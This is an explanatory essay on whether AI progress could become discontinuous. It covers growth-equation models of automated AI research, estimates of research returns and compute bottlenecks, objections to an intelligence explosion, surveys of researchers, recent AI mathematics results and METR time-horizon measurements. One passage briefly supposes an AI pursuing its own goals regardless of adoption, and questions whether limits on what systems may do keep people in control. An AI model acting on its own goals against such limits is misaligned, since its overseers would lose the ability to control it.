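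In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, and he kept to that date in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He expects people to merge with machines and become about a million times as intelligent by 2045. On this view, continued exponential growth is enough to produce superintelligence without a discontinuity. Many people at first thought 2029 was absurdly early. It no longer looks early after a year in which AI proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, and this is a success for forecasting from trends.

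Kurzweil's method still has weaknesses, because even accelerating trends can stop. The size of British warships followed a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* appeared about a decade before that date, weighed some five times as much as any earlier ship, and lost money for years. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Kurzweil can point out that new technologies have already carried computing past several such limits, but this doesn't show that another will appear next time.

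Kurzweil's longer charts, which show shrinking intervals between major events from the origin of life to the computer, are worse evidence. People remember recent events in more detail, so any list of milestones will tend to bunch up near the present. Kurzweil combined lists from many sources to avoid relying on his own choices, but those lists would tend to share this bias because their compilers also lived in the present.

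Kurzweil's curve forecasts smooth growth in computing, but that growth could still cause a sudden jump in what computers can do. The speed and range of planes improved gradually before 1919, when the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw a different lesson from history in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that people will stay in control of AI and that its effects will take decades to spread. They also count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal.

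Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Electricity shows why this last process takes so long. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factories gained little for about forty years. At first, owners just replaced a big steam engine with a big electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which let them arrange machines to suit the work, and retrained their workers to match. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators require proof of safety.

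The effect of AI on growth depends heavily on how long adoption takes. Suppose full use of AI would double world output. If adoption takes 40 years, it adds about 1.75 percentage points to annual growth, which is hard to distinguish from a strong period of ordinary progress. If it takes five years, it adds about 15 points, and world output would come close to doubling within four years, the pace in Christiano's test.

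There are good reasons to think AI will spread faster than electricity did. Electricity required wires to every factory, while an AI company can deliver a new model over the internet in a day. Unlike an electric motor, AI can also help reorganise the workplaces that adopt it, for instance by rewriting their software. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that rewriting the software is the easy part, and that better software won't make laws, habits and trust change any faster.

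That reply works well for hospitals and courts but much less well for AI companies, which can use a new model the day they finish it, without waiting for customers or, in most cases, regulators. If AI speeds up AI research, the technology could improve quickly while the rest of the economy is still adapting to older versions. Slow adoption also gives little protection against an AI that pursues its own goals, because such a system wouldn't wait for anyone to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary safeguards, such as limits on what a system may do, can keep people in control, and their forecast depends on that claim as much as on the history of electricity.

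Kurzweil forecasts what machines will be able to do, and these two critics of AI hype forecast how soon people will use those abilities, so all three could be partly right for a while. AI could improve quickly while the economy hardly changed. But the gap between what AI could do and what people let it do would grow every year, as the gap between planes and ships grew before 1919. The longer a barrier to using AI lasted, the bigger the jump would be when the barrier was removed.

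## Models of machines that improve machines

An AI company can use each new model to help build the next one, but people have never been able to use their brains to build better brains. If AI takes over the work of improving AI, each advance could bring the next one sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it becomes Good's intelligence explosion if it is strong enough to make AI progress accelerate by itself.

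Such an intelligence explosion would speed up progress without causing a discontinuity, because each step would come only a little faster than the last. Like Hanson, AI Impacts doubts that it would go far, because feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate. The group said it would find the argument stronger if quantitative models predicted very fast growth, and researchers have since built several.

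Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concentrate on software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). A better chip takes years to reach data centres, while a company can start using a better training method almost at once. The paper also estimates how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

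### The growth equation

Most models of the loop start from a short equation for A, a measure of what AI can do:

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

The left side is the number of points A gains per year, k is a constant, and the exponent r sets how much that gain depends on the level AI has already reached. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, so A grows by the same percentage every year. Each doubling takes longer than the last when r is below 1, and less time when r is above 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes one year.

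| Exponent r | First doubling (years) | Second | Third | Fourth | First ten together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,023 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 3.3 |

With an exponent of 1.5, infinitely many doublings would take only 3.4 years in total. The curve therefore reaches infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Kremer's curve for world population also has one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach that point. Something would slow it down first, but the equation could still describe its progress well until then.

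Better AI raises r by adding to the research workforce, but two effects lower it. One is that researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. Economists model this by multiplying output by 2<sup>λ</sup> each time the number of researchers doubles, with λ normally no higher than 1. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers get about 1.6 times as much done.

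The other drag is that ideas get harder to find, because people tend to find the easy ones first. If β measures this effect, each time A doubles, the same effort produces a percentage gain only 1/2<sup>β</sup> as large. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of medicine, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

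Suppose AIs do all the research, and an improvement makes them twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the larger workforce does 1.62 times as much work, but each percentage point of progress takes 1.41 times as much work, so growth speeds up by 15%. If β is 0.9, growth slows by 13% instead. In this model r equals 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β.

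Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. He considers it something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making themselves smarter.

### How long each round takes

Ability rises smoothly in the equation, but in practice a company has to design, train and test a new AI before it can help with research. Ord calls the time for one full round of improvement the generation time, and shows that it limits how explosive the growth can be.

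Suppose ability starts at 2 and squares every three months. It reaches 65,536 after one year and a 78-digit number after two. This is faster than any exponential growth, because the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Ability still never becomes infinite, because only eight rounds fit into two years and each makes a finite gain. In the smooth equation, any exponent high enough to make growth faster than exponential also leads to a singularity, where ability becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord finds that smooth models need unusual formulas to produce faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, but that such growth is the normal result of increasing returns when each round takes a fixed time.

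For their ability to become infinite by some date, AIs would have to complete infinitely many rounds of improvement before it. The rounds therefore have to get shorter, quickly enough for their total to stay finite. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit and there is no singularity. If the first takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years. Ability would then pass every level within two years, even if each round added only one point.

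Computing speeds had been doubling steadily when Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, considered in 1985 what would happen if AIs did the research behind this. Each doubling would make them think twice as fast, so the next would take half as long. If the first took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months and so on, and speed would become infinite after four years. The table compares this with a version in which no doubling can take less than three months.

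| Doublings completed | Total speed-up | Years needed with no minimum | Years needed with a three-month minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 times | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 times | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.88 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 times | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | 1 million times | Just under 4 | 7.75 |

With the minimum, every doubling from the fourth onwards takes three months, so growth becomes exponential. Speed then rises 16-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold a year at the start.

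There is likely to be some minimum time between generations of AI. Training runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. AIs can improve some things in seconds, such as the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He finds it plausible that AI progress would start at the pace of human research, speed up as AIs shortened the generation time, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off near some limit. The break would then be a change from one steady pace to another. That change could still be dangerous, since a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

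Nobody could recognise a coming singularity from its early stages alone. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that pattern continued, ability would stay finite on every date, even though it might seem to be heading for infinity. Whether there is a singularity depends on the whole future path, and high returns now can later fade or low ones rise. Ord accepts local measurements as limited evidence, but concludes that they can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He suggests that companies should also have to report their generation times.

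Some measures could even reach infinity without much happening. The average time an AI works before making a mistake becomes infinite if it stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, but this would only mean that it is perfectly reliable at those tasks.

### Whether the returns are high enough

Economists can estimate the ratio of λ to β more easily than either number alone. This ratio, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of the research that has gone into it. If the ratio is above 1, progress accelerates.

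Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the loop is probably strong enough. They put the returns between 1 and 4. On their account, the first AIs able to do all AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months, even with a fixed supply of chips. They thought companies could plausibly work around the two major obstacles they saw, which were the limited number of experiments those chips could run and the months it takes to train a new model. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

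In a worked example, Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress is over ten times as fast as at the start.

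That value of λ is suspiciously high. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than double. But lowering λ to 1 while keeping the ratio of λ to β the same gives a β of 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months instead of 17. The forecast still roughly holds because it depends mainly on that ratio.

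The ratio is uncertain. For two of the three areas, Ho and Whitfill's 90% range includes values below 1, which would mean no explosion. They measured research effort by counting people who had published papers, which may include too many people or too few. Computing power was also growing rapidly during the period, so some of the gains that seem to come from better ideas may have come from more chips. If so, the returns would be lower in an explosion where the supply of chips stayed the same. The returns could also be higher than estimated, for example because most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training.

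### Tadepalli's two conditions

In a model with a single measure of software quality, having more researchers is equivalent to having better ones, so enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the best AI scientist. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and instead splits AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

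An intelligence explosion requires AIs to improve fast enough in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AIs finish their share of the work ever faster, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, AIs can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to do all of it. Tadepalli therefore calculates a separate return for each, and both have to be above 1.

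AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the research staff of leading AI companies has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Converted to continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86. Dividing the efficiency rate by the staff rate gives 1.07.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Based on how long people take to do 96 test tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli counts only the part of the horizon's growth that came from better software, which is a little under half.

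The table gives the results, including 200,000 simulations that drew each uncertain input at random from a plausible range.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurred in the 49% of simulations where both conditions held. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence, which is noisy and comes from the past. A more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. The capability estimate of 3.45 also looks safer than it is, because it uses the central value for every input, whereas the median simulation gave 2.01.

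Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ widely. One, based on the price of running AI models, implies a 3.2-fold improvement each year. In another study, some of the same researchers retrained older designs and found that most of the gains from 2012 to 2023 depended on more computing power. The improvement that was independent of scale was only 2.6-fold over the whole period, or about 9% a year. Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns would be about 1.4 using only the first figure and about 0.1 using only the second, and a value of 0.1 would rule out an explosion. The central estimate of 1.07 pools these two figures with two others, so we can infer little from its closeness to 1.

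The model leaves out the computing power that AI companies need for experiments and training. People always do some of the tasks in it, so it can't describe fully automated research. If an AI had better judgement about what to study than any human, the model would count this only as a gain in efficiency. Growth is also smooth in the model, so every explosion leads to a singularity. Ord argues that an explosion wouldn't lead to a singularity if there were a minimum generation time.

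### Chips for experiments

Twenty million AI researchers would be of little use if most of them were waiting for chips to test their ideas on. How much a chip shortage would limit research depends on the elasticity of substitution, economists' measure of how well more of one input can make up for a lack of another. Suppose researchers and chips are equally important, and a company gets a million times as many researchers but no more chips. If the elasticity is 2, research output rises about 250,000-fold. If it is 0.5, output doesn't quite double.

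Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two models gave opposite results. In the basic model, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of the leading AI models, progress requires more of both, and an explosion would soon stall.

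The disagreement is partly about how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can learn from small tests, they can run more of them as AI gets more efficient. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones. Chan and colleagues note that if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, better algorithms alone don't remove the shortage of computing power, because they make the experiments and the training runs more efficient by the same proportion.

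Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch, which expects a shortage of compute to matter. Epoch argues that one input often can't make up for another elsewhere in the economy, and that this should affect what we expect of AI research. But Epoch knows of no good estimate of how well one input can replace another in AI research. AIs might avoid the problem by predicting more from small experiments or by finding improvements that need no experiments. Researchers already do the first to some extent when they extrapolate from very small models.

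*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, lists four shortages that could weaken the loop: human labour, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. Tadepalli's model covers only labour and computing power for running AI researchers, so including the other two could make an explosion look less likely.

### Thorstad's objections

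The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. Most of these models don't go that far. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its best-known defenders haven't provided it.

One of them, the philosopher David Chalmers, argued that smarter designers build proportionately smarter systems. His example was Alan Turing, who he said was only a little better than an average person at designing things, but designed a computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Ord's warning about local measurements supports Thorstad's reply.

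Thorstad also criticises a model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom supported the model by supposing that AI's ability had been doubling about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at a steady rate rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad concludes that ideas were getting harder to find, and that the same would happen to AIs doing research, because the difficulty lies in the problem, not the researcher.

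This is a good objection to Bostrom's model, but the history of chips also provides a reply. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they improved about three-millionfold over those 43 years, while the research needed for each doubling rose only 18-fold. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, their number could have grown three-millionfold too, far more than enough to keep up. Factories and their cost might still have prevented an explosion, but ideas getting harder to find would not have been enough. Newer models of AI research include diminishing returns, and in them too, diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. The outcome depends on whether the workforce grows fast enough to overcome them.

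Thorstad's next objections concern bottlenecks of the kind Amdahl's law describes, and physical limits. Transistors, for example, are already only about ten atoms wide. An explosion in software wouldn't need smaller transistors, but software has limits too, and Chan and colleagues accept that the returns must eventually fall below 1. In their example, software must improve about 360-fold before progress is ten times as fast. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible on the chips companies already have. This uncertainty is a much bigger problem for the claim Thorstad attacks, which requires growth to continue far longer.

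Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-millionfold from 1972 to 2022, but computers didn't become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only a linear rise in programs' ratings. But Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating any fixed opponent grow exponentially.

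That doesn't settle which scale is right for intelligence, and Thorstad can fairly ask what "a thousand times as intelligent" would mean. In the models of AI research, measuring how much research an AI gets done can partly avoid this question. The models then support a forecast about the pace of research, but a further argument is needed to reach Thorstad's target, a machine orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person.

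### What AI researchers expect

In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely a version of this argument was to be broadly correct. In this version, AIs do nearly all research and development, which speeds up further progress, including progress in AI. In less than five years, technology as a whole could be advancing more than ten times as fast.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of 299 researchers |
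| --- | --- |
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

Just over half thought the chance was about even or better. Opinion may have changed little since 2016, when over half of the researchers in an earlier survey gave a similar argument more than a 40% chance, according to Thorstad. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

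The most recent evidence is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports long interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but sceptical remarks about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Computing power was the most frequently mentioned constraint, coming up in 11 interviews. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to have more difficulty with the ideas.

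Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen at close range how earlier objections turned out to be wrong. More sceptical participants said companies have reason to exaggerate because they need to please investors. People who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join those companies.

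The sample can't show how common either view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 took part, ten of them recruited through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place a year before AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. One PhD student doubted that the language models of the time could come up with groundbreaking ideas, which is harder to doubt of current models.

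## What measurements of AI systems show

One of Bostrom's predictions is old enough to check. In a 2015 talk, he expected AI to take many years to reach the level of a mouse and then a chimpanzee, but to go from the level of a "village idiot" to that of the physicist Edward Witten almost immediately. He compared it to a train rushing through "Humanville Station" without stopping.

### Crossing the human range

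The prediction that AI will cross the human range very quickly assumes that this range is a narrow band among all possible minds, because the least intelligent human's brain has almost the same design as the most intelligent human's. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, objects that the most intelligent people may have a better copy of the same design. She compares this to a set of rocket cars, some of which can barely move because the fuel tank is broken. Repairing one of those cars might take an afternoon, but an engineer who has just built a first car that moves equally slowly may need two centuries to make it fast.

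Grace also explains why people would differ in ability no matter how hard it is to design a better brain. Harmful mutations keep appearing and natural selection keeps removing them, and the balance between the two determines how widely ability varies. A reader suggested that computers might also start out as poor copies of a good design. Grace replied that this would be strange in a field with so much effort behind it, since the best AI is by definition the best design anyone has. But something similar happened in late 2024, when language models became much better at mathematics and programming after companies trained them to reason at length before answering.

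The time machines have taken to cross the range varies enormously.

| Task | Level with a beginner or unpractised person | Ahead of the best people tested | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 1967 | 1997 | 30 |
| Go | By the 1980s | 2016 | 30 or more |
| Recognising images | 2013 | 2015 | 2 |

In 1967 a program called Mac Hack became the first to beat a person in a chess tournament, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go programs could play like beginners by the 1980s, but AlphaGo didn't beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, until 2016. In one image recognition test, the task is to identify the main object in a photograph from a thousand categories. One person with a little practice got about 12% wrong, and another with a lot of practice got about 5% wrong. Programs beat the first person's score around 2013 and the second's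 in early 2015.

Thirty years is a long time to cross the human range, so chess and Go support Grace. Image recognition supports Bostrom, but the human range there may be narrow because few people have ever trained hard to tell 120 breeds of dog apart. A quick crossing can result from a narrow range as well as from fast progress, and neither requires a discontinuity.

A single system can cross the range of human skill far faster than the field does. AlphaGo Zero did so at Go in three days, but mediocre Go programs had already existed for decades. The field's pace matters more than the single system's for how much warning people get.

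### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Progress in mathematics has come closest to Bostrom's image of a train speeding past human-level ability. In October 2021, OpenAI's best system solved 55% of a set of word problems written for schoolchildren, while a small group of children aged nine to twelve solved 60%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. About a tenth of the contestants reached the same standard.

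AI's first research results were modest. In November 2025, a model from the company Harmonic took six hours to solve one of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* reports that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of these problems, thought the problem was about as hard as a contest question. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve tried 67 problems, slightly improved the best known answer on 23 and matched it on 36. One of the mathematicians involved said an expert might have found any one of the results within a few months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

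Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates a change in pace to 20 May 2026, when an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem settled by a language model. In September, OpenAI announced that a model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. That question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a million dollars each. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that only one of the seven had been solved before.

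On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, and the proofs that VP ≠ VNP came three days later.

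In about five years, AI therefore went from a child's level to proving a theorem that no mathematician had proved. It went from the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months. This progress was much faster than in chess, though still slow enough for people to watch it happen. The range of human ability may also extend further than the theorem suggests. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof of the same hypothesis without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it, but if it is correct, one person proved the hypothesis at about the same time as AI did.

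Progress on the Riemann hypothesis is also a rare case where a jump can be measured in years. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, and mathematicians have tracked the share proven to do so. Norman Levinson proved it for a third of them in 1974, and by 2020 others had raised the share to about 41.6%, a gain of 8.3 points in 46 years. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the whole hypothesis but had raised the share to 67.2%. At the earlier pace, that 25.6-point gain would have taken about 140 years.

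This improvement in the bound is a discontinuity of more than a century by the standard AI Impacts applied to steamships and telegraphs. However, the jump is in one result that AI produced, not in AI's general ability. Few people had been working on the bound, and anyone who searches hundreds of mathematical records after a year like 2026 will find some that improved suddenly.

Few people expected the full proof so soon. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said in August that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. Understanding AI reports that a panel of forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that Terence Tao had speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

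Surprise at a proof is weak evidence of a discontinuity, because a theorem remains unproved until the last step is in place. There were intermediate steps toward the Riemann hypothesis too. Also on 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Even so, the mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times, in *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, that he had never expected to see that result in his lifetime, and that the full one was "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* says that Alpöge and Claude worked on the full hypothesis for about six weeks.

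### Strong and weak at once

Real AI systems have different levels of ability on different tasks, so Bostrom's image of a train at a single point on a track doesn't describe them well. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google looked for weak spots in AI models by collecting 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average fell to 86%.

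A small chance of error on each try is enough to cause such a drop. A model that is right 97% of the time has an 86% chance (0.97<sup>5</sup>) of getting all five of five independent tries right. The difference hardly matters to a user who asks once, but it could determine whether an agent finishes a job that requires reading hundreds of screens correctly.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks show a model's best performance and hide its worst. The exam was designed to find failures, so it exaggerates how often models fail in everyday use. But it shows that no single date will mark the arrival of human-level AI. If poor visual perception is all that stops a model from doing some job without help, an ordinary improvement in perception could cause a jump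 like the one planes made in 1919.

### Jumps that come from the score

From 2022 to 2023, researchers argued about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. For example, models in one family got almost no three-digit additions right until they reached about 13 billion connections, and then improved sharply. If such leaps were real and unpredictable, a slightly bigger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning.

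*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of the sudden leaps in language models' abilities came from how the tests were scored. Over 92% of the reported cases in a large collection of tests used one of two harsh scoring methods, one of which gave no credit unless the answer was perfect. When the researchers gave partial credit for each correct digit, the sudden improvement in arithmetic became gradual. They could also make image-recognition systems appear to improve suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

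Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer. The table shows how the chance of a perfect answer depends on the chance of getting each step right.

| Each step right | All ten steps right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a task has many steps and a model gets credit only if every step is correct, steady improvement can look like a sudden breakthrough. The score barely moves as accuracy per step rises from 50% to 70%, then jumps as it rises from 80% to 99%. Averaging scores across tasks can instead hide a sudden gain. If a model goes from 0% to 100% on one task out of a hundred, its average score rises by only one point.

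Later work partly supported each side. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On several tests, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value, even under more lenient scoring, so the scoring method can't explain every leap. But *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) showed that some leaps can be predicted. Giving small models extra training on a task made the improvement appear earlier. From this, the researchers could sometimes predict when models without the extra training would improve, using models trained with as little as a quarter of the computing power.

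The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because a bridge may fall down if even one in ten of its design calculations is wrong. The dispute therefore provides mostly evidence about threshold effects, and little evidence that the skill itself improves discontinuously.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, uses a measure with no maximum score. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how each system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

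In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, which multiplied them by 3.3 each year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which multiplies horizons by about ten each year. They found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

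| Model | Released | Time horizon (hours) | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 2–8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8–12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 | 5.3–61 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17 | 8.5–55 |

The first three rows come from METR's revised estimates, known as Time Horizon 1.1, and the last two from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

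At the seven-month pace, the horizon would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026 and would not have reached 27 hours until late 2027. AI is therefore about 13 months ahead of its old trend, but that lead did not come from any single model. The biggest step in the table's last three rows, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, took two and a half months and would have taken just over four at today's pace. AI Impacts counted a jump as a discontinuity only if it equaled at least ten years of progress. The time horizon's pace has changed, but nothing in it resembles a discontinuity.

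The change seems to have begun around 2024. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, at about the time companies began to train models to reason. Progress on the fourth, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, followed one straight line throughout. *METR Time Horizons*, which calculated the tenfold yearly growth, predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reasoning-style training takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing power. November's doubling time of 3.6 months is a little longer than 89 days, so this measure gives no sign of a further speed-up during 2026, although METR had changed its tasks again by then.

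Changing the test tasks can change the measured trend. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made progress since 2023 look faster than it had with the earlier tasks. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others take.

The ranges are also wide. The top of the range for Opus 4.6 is about 11 times the bottom, which is as much as horizons now grow in a year. A model could be a year ahead of the trend or a year behind it, and METR couldn't tell from this test alone.

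Forecasters have struggled with the same noise. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she thought her guess was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November, METR measured 27 hours on its new tasks, which is close to her original guess.

A 50% chance of success is also a low bar. Metavert puts the 80% horizon at a tenth to a quarter of the 50% one. If an AI had the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% one, because ln 0.8 is about a third of ln 0.5. The real gap is larger, which means that models fail some short software tasks while finishing some very long ones. *Humanity's First Exam* shows the same kind of unevenness.

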